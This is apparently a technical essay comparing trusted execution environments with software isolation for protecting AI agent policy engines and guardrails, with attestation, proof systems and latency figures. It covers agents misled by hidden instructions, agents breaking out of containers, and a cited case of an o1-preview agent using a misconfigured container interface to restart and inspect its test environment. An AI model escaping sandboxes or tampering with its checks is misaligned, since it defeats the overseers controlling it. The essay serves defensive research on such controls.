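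When the company later offers the model to the public, it loads the model into another enclave. That enclave compares the model's hash with the one in the published attestation and stops if they differ. Each user receives a signed statement that links the prompt, the response, the model and its score. A user who receives a harmful answer could take this statement to a regulator.

Schnabl and colleagues tested the idea on Nitro Enclaves with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Nitro has no protected GPU, so the model ran on CPUs.

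| Set-up | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with 4 cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| 4 cores, no enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 |
| Graphics processor, no enclave | 202 | $0.12 |

The paper reports an overhead of 21.7 times the cost of a graphics processor, but by its own prices, that is the ratio for the four cores without an enclave. With the enclave, the cost was about 48 times that of a graphics processor. Very little of this comes from the isolation, since the enclave ran only about 10% slower than the same number of cores without one. The rest comes from not using a graphics processor and from paying for a larger machine, part of which the enclave cannot use.

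An audit can run overnight, so its speed hardly matters. The same speed would be unacceptable for answering the public, because a 200-token answer would take almost two minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version with confidential GPUs to have an overhead of about five times. Omega lost little throughput in the H100's confidential mode, which suggests the overhead could be much lower.

The protocol allows a company to audit a compressed version of a model and deploy the full one, with an attestation that the first came from the second. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model in the enclave scored 51.4% and the uncompressed one 58.9%, partly because the two also ran with different context sizes. With a gap this large, a regulator has reason to ask whether their refusals differ too. Auditing the full model would be safer, because that is the version the public will use.

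### Publishing what the measurement should be

In Proof-of-Guardrail, the developer publishes the wrapper's source code, and users build it and compute the expected measurement themselves. This works only if the same source always produces exactly the same file. Publishing the source also lets attackers study the guardrail.

Few users will do any of this. Jin and colleagues expect most people to rely on a community of researchers to judge which guardrails are good. In practice, a browser or payment service would probably keep a list of approved measurements and check against it automatically.

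Attestable Audits uses a public log instead. The participants publish the enclave's software, the instructions for building it, the hashes of the model and test, and the signed results. Anyone can rebuild the software, and if researchers find a security flaw in one version, users can stop accepting that version's measurement. The test questions stay secret, so the public can confirm that the model was run on a particular test but has to trust the auditor and regulator that the test was good.

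Schnabl and colleagues also suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each reader can choose which attestation to trust. This makes the result harder to fake, but a flaw in any one of the products could then expose the confidential model and test.

### Proof without special hardware

All of this relies on the chipmakers. A zero-knowledge proof can avoid that reliance by showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. The model's owner publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights, and attaches a proof to each answer. Anyone can check the proof with ordinary software.

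Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, a system for proving what a language model computed, explains why this is so much work. The prover has to show that

y = F(W, x, r),

where W is the model's weights, x the prompt, r a random seed and y the output. It does so by committing to the intermediate values of the calculation and showing that each follows from earlier ones. A text of 16,384 tokens run through a model with 32 billion parameters produces about 600 billion such values.

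The calculation also has to be exact. Language models normally use rounded decimals, whose sum can change with the order in which the processor adds them. Solberg therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. To save time, *Sable* does its arithmetic modulo a prime number, p, slightly below 2³¹, so numbers start again from zero when they reach p. Some sums can reach 2³⁰, which leaves little margin below p. If a value reached p, a cheating prover could present a wrong result that still satisfied the equations. Every step therefore needs limits that keep the values below p.

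These proofs have become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. *Sable* proves 4,096 tokens from its 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor, which is still 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Each proof is about 135 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check. *Sable*'s proofs are also not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights, so they suit only models that are already public.

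Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, hides the model's weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that it needed about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference on average, and 94 times at the heaviest load. A proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB and takes about 17 seconds to check. The tested model has 400 billion parameters, with about 17 billion active for each token. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

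FlashProve cannot yet handle more than 1,024 tokens at once, which is very short for an agent, and by default it proves only one token of the answer. Its proofs apply only to the whole-number model, so a company would have to serve that model to its customers. The whole-number model's answers differ from those of the ordinary one. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token.

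At these ratios, proving a guardrail check that needs one second of processor time would take 41 to 94 seconds, compared with about a tenth of a second to sign an attestation. A policy engine that applies a few rules involves far less calculation and should be much easier to prove, but *Sable* and FlashProve were built for language models. Their proofs also cover only the model's calculation, so they would not show that the agent's tool calls went through the guardrail, whereas an attestation covers the wrapper that is supposed to ensure this. The two methods could be combined, with the provider of an outside guardrail model proving which model it ran and an enclave protecting the wrapper that calls it.

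Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation mainly provide privacy, rather than proof that the checks ran. With homomorphic encryption, a server can process data that it cannot read, and in multi-party computation several servers each hold only part of the data. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) proposes ways to add verification to both methods. It notes that both add significant overhead, and that much of the overhead in multi-party computation comes from messages between the servers.

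A faster option is to check only a sample of the calculation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate values and then reveals those along a few paths through the model. For Llama 2 7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and verification 12.4 milliseconds, while zkLLM, a full proof system, needed 388 seconds to prove the same model's output. But a small change to the calculation may escape any one sample, and each check reveals some of the model's weights. Sampling could suit a regulator who tests thousands of replies and fines any company caught cheating, but a payment service deciding on a single transfer needs stronger evidence.

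## The case against putting governance in special hardware

Most companies that deploy an agent have no reason to sabotage their own policy engine. The company in the payment example wrote the rules, runs the machine, and loses the money if a false invoice gets through. Its main worry is an agent that makes mistakes or follows instructions hidden in a document. Some critics argue that ordinary software can stop such an agent from tampering with the rules, so a TEE adds nothing useful. Others accept that some threats require more than software but do not trust the companies that make the chips.

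### Keeping a misled agent away from the rules

An ordinary server can protect the policy check from the agent. Operating systems have kept programs apart for decades, so the company can run the policy engine under an account whose files the agent has no permission to change, in a separate container, or on another machine. It can also give the bank credentials only to a gateway, so that every payment the agent makes has to go through it. The agent then can neither alter the check nor avoid it, which meets the first two of Anderson's requirements as far as the agent is concerned.

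Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) argues from the same precedent. The toolkit is free software that borrows ideas from operating systems and checks an agent's actions against rules before they run. In another post, Microsoft compares most agent frameworks to a computer that runs every process as root, the account with unlimited permissions. The usual fix is access control, which needs no special hardware.

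*Specifying AI-SDLC Processes* (Prifti, De Meo and Provetti, 2026) presents a language for specifying who may do what when people and agents write software together. The system enforces the separation of roles through the tools. The modes for writing and reviewing code use different servers, and the server for writing code has no tool for merging it. Validators must also approve each task before it runs, and the system then issues a single-use signed token.

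Prifti and colleagues tested this kind of enforcement on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Agents given a bug-fixing method as written instructions did no better than with a plain prompt. When ordinary code made them follow the same method, the share of bugs they fixed rose by 14 to 22 percentage points. This supports the view that rules work better in code than in a prompt, although the test measured the quality of the work, not its security.

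### How long software checks take

In Prifti and colleagues' system, evaluating a policy or verifying a token takes less than 0.05 milliseconds. Adding an entry to the audit log on disk takes 0.127 milliseconds, and saving a checkpoint, which lets the system resume after an interruption, takes 0.672 milliseconds. Governance adds 33.3 milliseconds to a whole task, or 1.1% of a three-second model call. The researchers attribute most of the added time to writing records to disk. One log entry and one checkpoint together take less than a millisecond, so a task must involve many such writes or other work that they did not time separately.

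The 33.3 milliseconds also exclude the time validators take to produce an answer, because the researchers replaced every model, including the validators, with a stub that answers at once. A validator that is itself a language model and takes three seconds would double the length of a three-second step.

Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) gives much lower figures for the Agent Governance Toolkit:

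| Set-up | Median time per action | 99% of actions finish within |
|---|---|---|
| No governance | 0.0005 ms | 0.0007 ms |
| Policy rules only | 0.0086 ms | 0.0321 ms |
| Rules, trust score, privilege check and audit log | 0.0690 ms | 0.4160 ms |

The number of rules has little effect on evaluation time. Even with 100 rules, the median evaluation takes 0.019 milliseconds. The audit log accounts for 68% of the median time for the full set of checks, because the toolkit hashes each entry into a chain that reveals later changes. In its announcement, Microsoft advertises less than 0.1 milliseconds for 99% of checks, which is true of the rules alone but not of the full set.

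Microsoft ran this benchmark on one Windows PC, inside a single program, without using the disk or the network. The figures therefore measure how fast the rules run with no isolation. Moving the policy engine to another machine would add 1 to 10 milliseconds per network round trip, according to Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*. For a governed message between agents on different machines, Microsoft expects a total of 5 to 50 milliseconds, mostly for the network and checking signatures. Omega's policy check takes about 40 milliseconds, which is in the same range. For an agent that takes several seconds per step, speed is therefore a weak reason to prefer software separation to a TEE.

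### Where software separation stops

The protection depends heavily on how a company sets up the software. In its simplest form, Microsoft's toolkit runs inside the agent's own program, so an agent that can run code there could presumably replace the function that checks it. The toolkit sorts agents into "execution rings" modelled on a processor's privilege levels, but it enforces them in software, whereas the processor would enforce Omega's. Microsoft describes the toolkit as middleware and does not claim that it isolates anything at the operating-system or hardware level. According to *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, an outside site's summary, the project's documentation recommends running agents in separate containers.

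The toolkit also allows every action if nobody has loaded a policy, and the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed". Microsoft recommends a strict mode that blocks any action the rules do not allow.

A simple mistake can also defeat separation. Prifti and colleagues cite a security test in which an agent running on OpenAI's o1-preview used a misconfigured container interface to restart and inspect the test environment from outside. They blame the lack of any barrier beyond the agent's own compliance. But the case also shows that a container protects the rules only when configured correctly, and the same is true of a TEE that holds both the agent and the policy engine.

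Other failures would be the same in any hardware. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a customer database and post to Slack, a workplace chat service. The toolkit approves each action separately, so the agent can post the customer list. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to close such gaps by judging each action in light of earlier ones. The software intervened in 94.8% of the events that broke a policy, while agents still completed 86.9% of their tasks. The 5.2% of violations it missed would also get through in a TEE.

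The strongest objection to running governance in ordinary software is that the administrator stays in control. Prifti and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who obtains the signing key can defeat their tokens. A company that trusts its administrators still has to worry about an intruder who has stolen one of their passwords.

Adding more validators helps only up to a point. Prifti and colleagues simulated five validators, each correct 70% of the time when honest, and required all five to approve. When three were compromised and approved everything, 2.2% of bad tasks got through. When four were compromised, 14.8% did. If all five run on one machine, an intruder who controls it can compromise them all, and then every bad task gets through.

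### Whether chipmakers have earned the trust

Critics of TEEs argue that the hardware only changes whom the user has to trust. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* makes this point about services that run AI models in TEEs. Instead of trusting the cloud provider, the user trusts Intel, AMD or NVIDIA to have designed the protection correctly, and researchers are still finding new flaws in processors. Outsiders cannot inspect the finished chip and usually have to accept some unpublished firmware. According to the same article, users cannot fully verify any private AI cloud today.

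Some of the strongest doubts come from people who work on private messaging. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) question whether TEEs on a company's servers solve the privacy problem that AI features create. They worry less about AI that runs entirely on the user's device. Their article, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, is about private messages, not the governance of agents. In *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg also prefers local processing and says that confidential cloud computing has "shaky foundations", especially against a company as powerful as Meta.

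This objection is weaker for governance code. A messaging app can avoid the server altogether and rely on end-to-end encryption, which protects messages better than a TEE would. A company's policy engine usually runs on an ordinary server already, so a TEE raises its protection. Secrecy also matters less for governance code, because a company can often tolerate a leak of its payment rules, though not of its signing key.

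In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier explains that TEEs divide trust between the company that runs the chip and the company that secures it. A cloud provider that wanted to alter a customer's policy engine would need the chipmaker's help or a flaw in the chip. This is an improvement if the two companies have no reason to work together, but it offers little to a government that suspects both. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, written during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that TEEs could be a robust way to restrict and monitor AI. One reader replied that companies had spent decades using TEEs against their own customers, for example to enforce copy protection.

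Even sound hardware needs careful software around it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of a system that summarises users' messages inside TEEs. The auditors found several vulnerabilities that undermined its privacy, and Meta, which owns WhatsApp, fixed them before release. The auditors warn that any unmeasured input can become a vulnerability. In a policy engine, an obvious example is a rule file loaded after the TEE starts. The audit suggests that experts can make such systems much safer, but that an attestation gives little assurance until somebody has examined the attested code.

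The outsider can run the check itself, which is the closest equivalent of local processing. A bank that distrusts the company's policy engine can keep the list of approved suppliers on its own server and refuse payments to anyone else. The bank then needs no TEE or attestation, but the company has to show the bank its rules and whatever data they use. A TEE is more useful when neither side wants to hand its data to the other, or when too many outsiders depend on the check for each to run its own.

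### Running a TEE from day to day

Price and scarcity matter most for guardrails that are language models. The H100 relies on a TEE in the main processor, so the company has to find a machine that has both an H100 and a processor with a TEE. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a common pairing of the H100 with an AMD EPYC chip. A rule-based policy engine needs no graphics processor and can share a confidential virtual machine with other governance code.

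Debugging is harder because the isolation that protects against dishonest administrators also keeps out the engineers who maintain the system. Code Like Girl's *How WhatsApp Built Cloud AI Without Breaking Its Biggest Promise?*, by a former WhatsApp engineer, notes that even the people who operate WhatsApp's protected service cannot log in and inspect it in the normal way. If a policy engine wrongly blocks payments, engineers can run the same code on an ordinary test machine, but they may not have the private data that caused the fault.

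Updates cause further problems. Every new version of the policy engine has a new measurement, which the payment service must add to its approved list. If sealed storage is tied to the measurement, the old version must also hand over its spending totals and audit log before it shuts down. Flaws in the chip are harder to manage because the company has to wait for the vendor to fix them. Canvas' *TEE Foundations*, a set of notes on building with Intel TDX, warns that vendors may keep a flaw secret at first and then give customers little time to install the fix, though it still rates TEEs as more secure than ordinary cloud hardware. Attestation does not always reveal a missing fix. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, some machines still passed as trusted in 2022, months after researchers had disclosed their flaws.

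A company can also come to depend on one vendor. Intel dropped SGX from its consumer processors in 2021, according to the same timeline. Intel's *Trusted Execution Environments (TEE)* (2025) shows that the company's attestation service then supported only Intel TEEs, though Intel planned to add others. Software is easier to move, and Microsoft's toolkit runs on any cloud or on a company's own machines. Microsoft has since added a common format for specifying where in an agent's work checks happen, whichever policy engine evaluates them. A company can limit its dependence by using confidential virtual machines, which both Intel and AMD support, but it still has to handle each maker's attestation.

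### Which threat calls for which isolation

The two sides mostly have different attackers in mind.

| Threat | Isolation it requires | What a TEE adds |
|---|---|---|
| A document misleads an agent that can only call tools | A gateway that holds the credentials and checks every call | Nothing |
| A misled agent runs its own code | A separate container, virtual machine or computer for the policy engine | Little, unless the agent breaks out |
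| The agent breaks out and takes over its host | A separate computer for the policy engine, or a TEE with the agent outside it | Protection for a policy engine on the same computer |
| An administrator, or someone with a stolen password, changes the rules | A computer under different administrators, or a TEE | Protection for the key and rules, if the payment service accepts only attested approvals |
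| An attacker takes over the cloud provider's hypervisor | A computer outside that provider's control, or a TEE that excludes the hypervisor | The same protection |
| A dishonest operator claims to run checks that it has switched off | Remote attestation, or a check on the outsider's own computer | Proof of which check ran |
| The operator attacks the chip physically | A computer that the operator cannot reach | Uncertain protection |
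| The rules are wrong or the inputs are false | No isolation helps | Nothing |

The software side is right about a misbehaving agent, and the TEE side has the better case against a dishonest operator whom outsiders cannot check in any other way. A compromised host at an honest company is harder to settle. If the policy engine runs on a second machine with different administrators, the intruder must break into both. A TEE protects the engine even on a machine the intruder controls, but the intruder can still feed it false inputs or shut it down. A company with its own servers may find the second machine simpler. A cloud customer has more reason to use a TEE, because a second machine would depend on the same provider as the first.

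## What crossing the boundary costs, and how the costs add up

A policy engine in a protected region must receive each request from outside and send its verdict back out. The earlier tests of whole systems measured this crossing together with everything else that runs more slowly under protection. Omega's checks therefore appeared to add almost no delay, while its agents took about a third longer per turn than agents in containers. Timing the crossing separately shows which part of the delay a designer can reduce.

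On the server hardware that researchers have timed most closely, a round trip across the boundary takes 2 to about 12 microseconds (millionths of a second). If a model takes 1.67 seconds to write its next step, well over a thousand round trips would fit into 1% of that time. Longer delays come from moving a lot of data, waking processors from sleep, and running a guardrail model on a protected graphics processor.

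### What happens during a crossing

Suppose the payment check runs in an SGX enclave. When the agent's software calls a function in the enclave, Intel's library finds the enclave, takes a lock, looks for a free slot for the call, and saves some of the processor's registers. The instruction EENTER then checks the enclave's control records, turns off debugging and tracing, stores the caller's remaining registers, and loads the enclave's. After the check, EEXIT does the reverse.

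The crossing also slows down the work that follows it. A processor stores the physical locations of recently used memory addresses in a small table, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). When the program leaves the enclave, the processor deletes the enclave's entries from this table. According to *A Comprehensive Benchmark Suite for Intel SGX* (2022), it has to refill the table on return, and before adding an entry for a page of protected memory, it checks a second table that records what the page is for. *SGX Switchless Calls Made Configless* (2023) attributes most of the overhead of a crossing to clearing the TLB and the processor's caches.

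Code in an enclave cannot call the operating system. To read a file, look up the time or write to a log on disk, the policy engine has to leave the enclave, let outside code do the work, and come back in. One payment check could therefore involve several crossings, depending on how the engine's developers wrote it.

A confidential virtual machine contains its own operating system, so it handles most of these requests internally. It exits only when it needs the hypervisor or a device. The hypervisor cannot read the encrypted registers, so many instructions that need its help first raise an exception inside the virtual machine. The virtual machine's kernel then determines which data the hypervisor needs and passes on only that. An ordinary virtual machine skips this step. On Intel TDX, the exit also goes through the TDX module, a layer of trusted software between the virtual machine and the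 hypervisor.

Arm's designs divide the processor's time between "worlds". TrustZone has two, and Forough and colleagues count four in the newer CCA. To switch worlds, firmware saves the current world's registers and loads those of the next.

### How long one crossing takes

The classic measurements for SGX come from Weisse, Bertacco and Austin (2017), in *Regaining Lost Cycles with HotCalls*. On a 4 GHz Intel processor, they timed calls to an enclave function that did nothing. They could time only the full round trip because the clock they used does not work inside an enclave. Across 200,000 runs, the median was 8,640 processor cycles, or 2.2 microseconds, compared with about 150 cycles for an ordinary call to the operating system. When they emptied the processor's cache before each call, the median rose to 14,170 cycles, or 3.5 microseconds.

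Most later discussions quote a figure near the fast end of this range, but the slower figure is a better guide for governance. An agent requests a verdict every few seconds, and between requests other programs will usually have pushed the enclave's data out of the cache. A busy web server would get the faster figure because its frequent calls keep that data in the cache.

Sending data with the call takes slightly longer. Passing 2 KB into the enclave, more than enough for a payment request, took about 1,200 extra cycles. Getting 2 KB back took more than twice as long, because Intel's library first filled the buffer with zeros, one byte at a time, to keep leftover secrets from leaking. As a workaround, Weisse and colleagues recommend using a buffer that carries data both ways, which was faster because the library copied data into it instead of zeroing it.

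Different hardware support can make the switch itself much shorter. *HyperEnclave* (2022), an open enclave design for processors from several manufacturers, takes about 120 cycles to switch in one mode and about 880 in another. These figures exclude the software preparation that Weisse and colleagues included, and the paper describes the complete calls as comparable with SGX's.

*Confidential VMs Explained* (Misono, Stavrakakis and colleagues, 2024) provides the most thorough measurements for confidential virtual machines. The team wrote a small kernel program that forced the machine to exit 100,000 times and averaged the results. Bodea and colleagues separately timed a switch between two of SEV-SNP's privilege levels, which Omega is meant to use to separate an agent from its policy engine.

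| Trip across the boundary and back | With protection | Ordinary equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| SGX function call, data in cache | 2.2 µs | 0.04 µs (call to the operating system) |
| SGX function call, cache emptied | 3.5 µs | not measured |
| SEV-SNP call to the hypervisor | 3.9 µs | 1.1 µs |
| TDX call to the hypervisor | 12.1 µs | 1.8 µs |
| Switch between SEV-SNP privilege levels | 10.2 µs | none |

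The exception inside the virtual machine accounts for part of the time on SEV-SNP and TDX. When Misono and colleagues called the hypervisor directly, the trip took 3.0 microseconds on SEV-SNP and 9.0 on TDX. They suspect, but did not show, that the TDX module causes most of the remaining difference. Intel lent them the TDX machine and approved the results for publication, so they are less likely to have overstated TDX's delays.

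A switch between privilege levels takes longer than a simple exit because it normally goes through the hypervisor in each direction. Bodea and colleagues measured 24,465 cycles for the round trip on a 2.4 GHz processor.

The timings described earlier for AWS Nitro's socket link and Arm CCA cover whole exchanges, so they only roughly indicate how long the crossing takes. The delay was about 0.13 seconds extra for Jin and colleagues' call to Llama Guard, and about 0.03 seconds for a prompt and its answer in AgenTEE. Both delays are thousands of times longer than an exit from SEV-SNP, which suggests that software and data handling account for most of each delay.

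### Moving data in and out

Network cards and disks cannot normally read a confidential virtual machine's private memory. To send a packet, the machine has to copy it into a shared area, called a bounce buffer, that the device can read. For incoming packets, the device writes to the bounce buffer and the machine copies the data into private memory.

This makes little difference for short messages. Misono and colleagues found that a small test packet's round trip took about 17 microseconds longer with a SEV-SNP machine than with an ordinary virtual machine, and the difference on TDX was similar. Reading or writing a small block on disk took 16 microseconds longer on SEV-SNP and 54 microseconds longer on TDX. A policy engine that receives requests over a network would therefore answer only a few hundredths of a millisecond later in a confidential machine, not counting the time to encrypt its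 messages.

Large transfers slow down much more. In a test that sent data as fast as possible, SEV-SNP cut the rate from 91 to 72 gigabits a second, and TDX cut it from 302 to 120. When the ordinary virtual machines also had to use a bounce buffer, their rates fell to 74 and 130, so copying data through the buffer explains nearly all of the loss. A verdict on a payment is far too small for this slowdown to matter, but an agent that moves large files through a protected gateway could be affected.

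A lightly loaded machine can also be slow, because a virtual processor that runs out of work halts, which causes an exit, and the next packet has to wake it. In a test with many separate packets, the rate dropped from 3.2 to 1.0 gigabits a second on SEV-SNP and from 5.5 to 1.0 on TDX, although the processors were idle much of the time. Making the idle processors keep checking for work instead of halting raised the rates to 4.4 and 3.9. The effect depends heavily on the set-up. Misono and colleagues cite another study of SEV-SNP that found a loss of only 3% to 4% in the same kind of test.

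A policy engine for slow agents spends most of its time in this idle state, so many of its requests will have to wake a processor. Waking it adds only microseconds to a single verdict, too little to notice.

The web server test most closely resembles a policy engine that serves many agents at once. With 300 encrypted connections open, the server handled 10% fewer requests on SEV-SNP and 31% fewer on TDX. Without halting, the losses were 4% and 10%. A company with thousands of agents might need a somewhat larger machine, but each agent would not necessarily wait 10% or 31% longer.

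Memory access is only slightly slower once the policy engine is running. Reading a random address took 16 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) longer on both platforms. The first use of each page takes much longer because the virtual machine must first accept the page. Filling 32 GB for the first time took 28 seconds on SEV-SNP instead of 18, or about a third of a second extra per gigabyte. A second program that used the same memory ran at almost normal speed. An engine that runs all day therefore has this delay only once, after start-up.

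SGX can slow a program much more if the program does not fit in protected memory. In one test by Weisse and colleagues, a program that needed 96 MB ran 5.2 times slower in an enclave, probably because the machine had only 93 MB of protected memory and had to keep moving pages in and out. A large database of approved suppliers could cause the same problem.

### Guardrail models and the graphics processor

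A small guardrail model may not need a graphics processor. Misono and colleagues ran BERT-Large, an older language model that developers often adapt to classify text, on ordinary processors. With eight virtual processors, it handled 2.2 inputs a second on SEV-SNP, the same as in an ordinary virtual machine. On TDX, it handled 3.5 a second, compared with 3.6 in an ordinary virtual machine.

Adding processors widened the gap. The loss was 16% with 64 virtual processors on the AMD machine and 18% with 56 on the Intel one. The Intel TDX machine exited almost 100,000 times a second, mainly because threads kept going to sleep while they waited for one another. At about 12 microseconds each, these exits would take up little more than one of the 56 processors, so most of the loss presumably came from one late thread holding up the others. Keeping idle processors awake reduced the losses to 2.3% on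 AMD and 4.3% on Intel. For a small classifier, several modest virtual machines may therefore work better than one large one.

Larger guardrail models need a confidential GPU. On an NVIDIA H100 (Hopper generation), the CPU encrypts the data and copies it into a bounce buffer, and the GPU fetches and decrypts it. The model's weights are transferred this way once, when the model loads. After that, each request sends only a prompt and commands to the GPU and returns a few words of text.

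Bodea and colleagues measured how long Llama 3.1 8B took to produce its first token, a word or part of a word.

| Set-up | Passing on the request | Inference | Returning the result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | 2.6 ms | 15.4 ms | 2.4 ms | 20.4 ms |
| Ordinary virtual machine | 5.1 ms | 16.1 ms | 1.5 ms | 22.7 ms |
| Confidential virtual machine | 3.9 ms | 26.1 ms | 1.8 ms | 31.8 ms |
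| Omega | 2.2 ms | 28.7 ms | 0.4 ms | 31.3 ms |

Inference in the confidential machine took 10 milliseconds longer than in the ordinary one, an increase of 62%. Omega's inference was even slower, but Omega made up the time by passing requests and results through shared memory.

The same researchers found that the model's throughput fell by less than 3%, a smaller loss than these figures suggest, because the two tests measured different things. A delay of 10 milliseconds before the first token matters much less in an answer of several hundred tokens, which takes seconds to generate. The throughput test also sent only one request a second, each for up to 512 tokens. If the graphics processor had spare capacity at that rate, the test would have hidden some of the slowdown.

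A guardrail is closer to the first-token test because it reads a message and outputs only a word or two, such as "safe", so most of its running time is the delay before the first token. By these figures, a guardrail model of this size would take about 40% longer on protected hardware, or 9 milliseconds. If the guardrail screened the input, the tool call and the output of every step, the protection would add 27 milliseconds, or 1.6% of a 1.67-second step.

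The speed of transfers into the graphics processor matters more for a company that loads each of several guardrail models on demand. Every load sends gigabytes of weights through the bounce buffer, and Misono and colleagues note that such transfers are limited by how fast the main processor can encrypt and copy data. A newer standard called TDISP would let an approved device read the virtual machine's private memory directly over an encrypted link. The processors that Misono and colleagues tested in 2024 did not support TDISP, but Intel and AMD planned to add it to later chips.

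### Adding the delays together

The delay that an isolated check adds to one action has three parts:

added delay per action = crossings × cost per crossing + check time + attestation time ÷ actions per attestation

When a tool call passes through Omega, the agent calls Omega's functions twice, once to query the model and once to use the tool. Each call involves two switches between privilege levels, and the four switches take 10.2 microseconds each, or 0.04 milliseconds in total. The policy check takes 39.8 milliseconds, which is 99.9% of the 39.84-millisecond total without attestation. That total is about 2.4% of the 1.67 seconds that the model takes.

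Even 0.04 milliseconds is probably too high. The 10.2 microseconds cover a round trip, but Bodea and colleagues seem to apply this figure to each of the two switches in a call. If each switch is half a round trip, the crossings take 0.02 milliseconds.

Suppose an outsider also wants an attestation for every action, and each attestation takes 98 milliseconds, as in Jin and colleagues' system. The total rises to 138 milliseconds, about 8% of the model's time. If one attestation covers 100 actions, it adds about 1 millisecond per action.

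The next table varies the check and the attestation and holds the four crossings and the model time constant. The faster check is Microsoft's toolkit with its full set of rules, trust score and log. The slower one is Llama Guard called from an enclave, as in Jin and colleagues' setup.

| Check | Check time | Attestation per action | Total delay | Share of a 1.67 s model call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
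| Omega's policy check | 39.8 ms | none | 39.8 ms | 2.4% |
| Omega's policy check, proof for every action | 39.8 ms | 98 ms | 137.8 ms | 8.3% |
| Omega's policy check, one proof per 100 actions | 39.8 ms | 1 ms | 40.8 ms | 2.4% |
| Microsoft's toolkit | 0.07 ms | none | 0.11 ms | 0.007% |
| Llama Guard on an outside server | 550 ms | none | 550 ms | 33% |

These inputs come from different platforms, so the totals do not predict how any real system would perform. The crossing time comes from a test of AMD's hardware, the check time from an Omega prototype without privilege levels, and the attestation time from AWS. Microsoft ran its toolkit on a Windows PC with no isolation. Attestation times vary especially widely. Misono and colleagues obtained a signed report in 6.2 milliseconds from SEV-SNP and 2.8 milliseconds from TDX, whereas Omega takes about 200 milliseconds to attest a user's input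 and output.

The inputs differ so much in size, however, that the main result is unlikely to change. The choice of check affects the delay far more than the crossing does. Omega's check also takes hundreds of times longer than Microsoft's. Bodea and colleagues do not break down the 39.8 milliseconds, but rules of this kind should not need that long, so the delay likely comes from how the prototype calls its policy engine. A faster connection to the engine could save more time than any hardware improvement. The crossings would then make up a larger share of the delay. In the row for Microsoft's toolkit, they make up over a third of it, though the total is only a ninth of a millisecond.

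The formula also counts time that has nothing to do with isolation. A company that already runs Omega's policy check on an ordinary server waits 39.8 milliseconds for it. Moving the check into a TEE would add only the time for the crossings, any attestation, and any slowdown in the check itself. A 10% slowdown would add about 4 milliseconds, or about 0.2% of the model's time. A fair test of isolation would compare the same check inside and outside the TEE, as Jin and colleagues did for Llama Guard.

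Crossings matter only when an action needs a great many of them. At 10.2 microseconds each, about 1,600 crossings would add 1% to a 1.67-second step. An agent that only calls tools will not make that many in one step. Over the whole 786-turn run that Yuan and colleagues recorded, four crossings a turn would have added 32 milliseconds. An agent separated from its own operating system, as in Omega's full design, could come closer to 1,600 per step. A narrow boundary around the policy engine avoids this, because the agent crosses it only to ask for a verdict.

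Crossings also use processor time, which matters on a server that handles many agents. Weisse and colleagues calculated that 200,000 SGX exits a second would use 41% of a 4 GHz processor core. With four crossings per action and one action every two seconds, it would take 100,000 agents to reach that rate. Ordinary databases and web servers reach such rates, which is why early users of SGX complained about its speed. SGX reduced performance by as much as 79% in three network programs that the researchers tested.

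### Ways to reduce the delay, and their price

The best-known remedy, HotCalls by Weisse and colleagues, avoids the crossing by having the enclave and the outside program communicate through ordinary shared memory. To make a request, one side takes a lock, writes down which function it wants and where the data is, sets a flag and releases the lock. A worker thread on the other side keeps checking the flag and, when it is set, runs the function and marks the request as done. Neither side enters or leaves the enclave, so the processor does not have to switch contexts. More than three quarters of these calls took less than 620 cycles, or 0.16 microseconds, and the three network programs handled 2.6 to 3.7 times as many requests as with ordinary SGX calls.

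The shared-memory method ties up a processor core that does nothing but wait for requests. *Speeding up enclave transitions for IO-intensive applications* (2021) points out that this is worthwhile only when the enclave is fairly busy. Each call saves about 8,000 cycles and a 4 GHz core runs through 4 billion cycles a second, so by a rough calculation the enclave must handle about 500,000 calls a second to save as many cycles as the waiting core uses. No company's agents are likely to need that many payment checks. Some designs therefore use ordinary calls when the enclave is quiet and shared memory when it is busy. HotCalls can put its worker to sleep after a period without requests, but the next request then has to wake it.

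Shared memory also needs careful handling, because the host can change it at any time. If the policy engine reads a payment request directly from shared memory and approves the account number, the host could replace that number before the engine signs the approval. The engine therefore has to copy the request into protected memory first, then check and sign that copy. Skipping the copy would save up to about 3,000 cycles for a 2 KB buffer, or less than a microsecond, which is too little to justify the risk.

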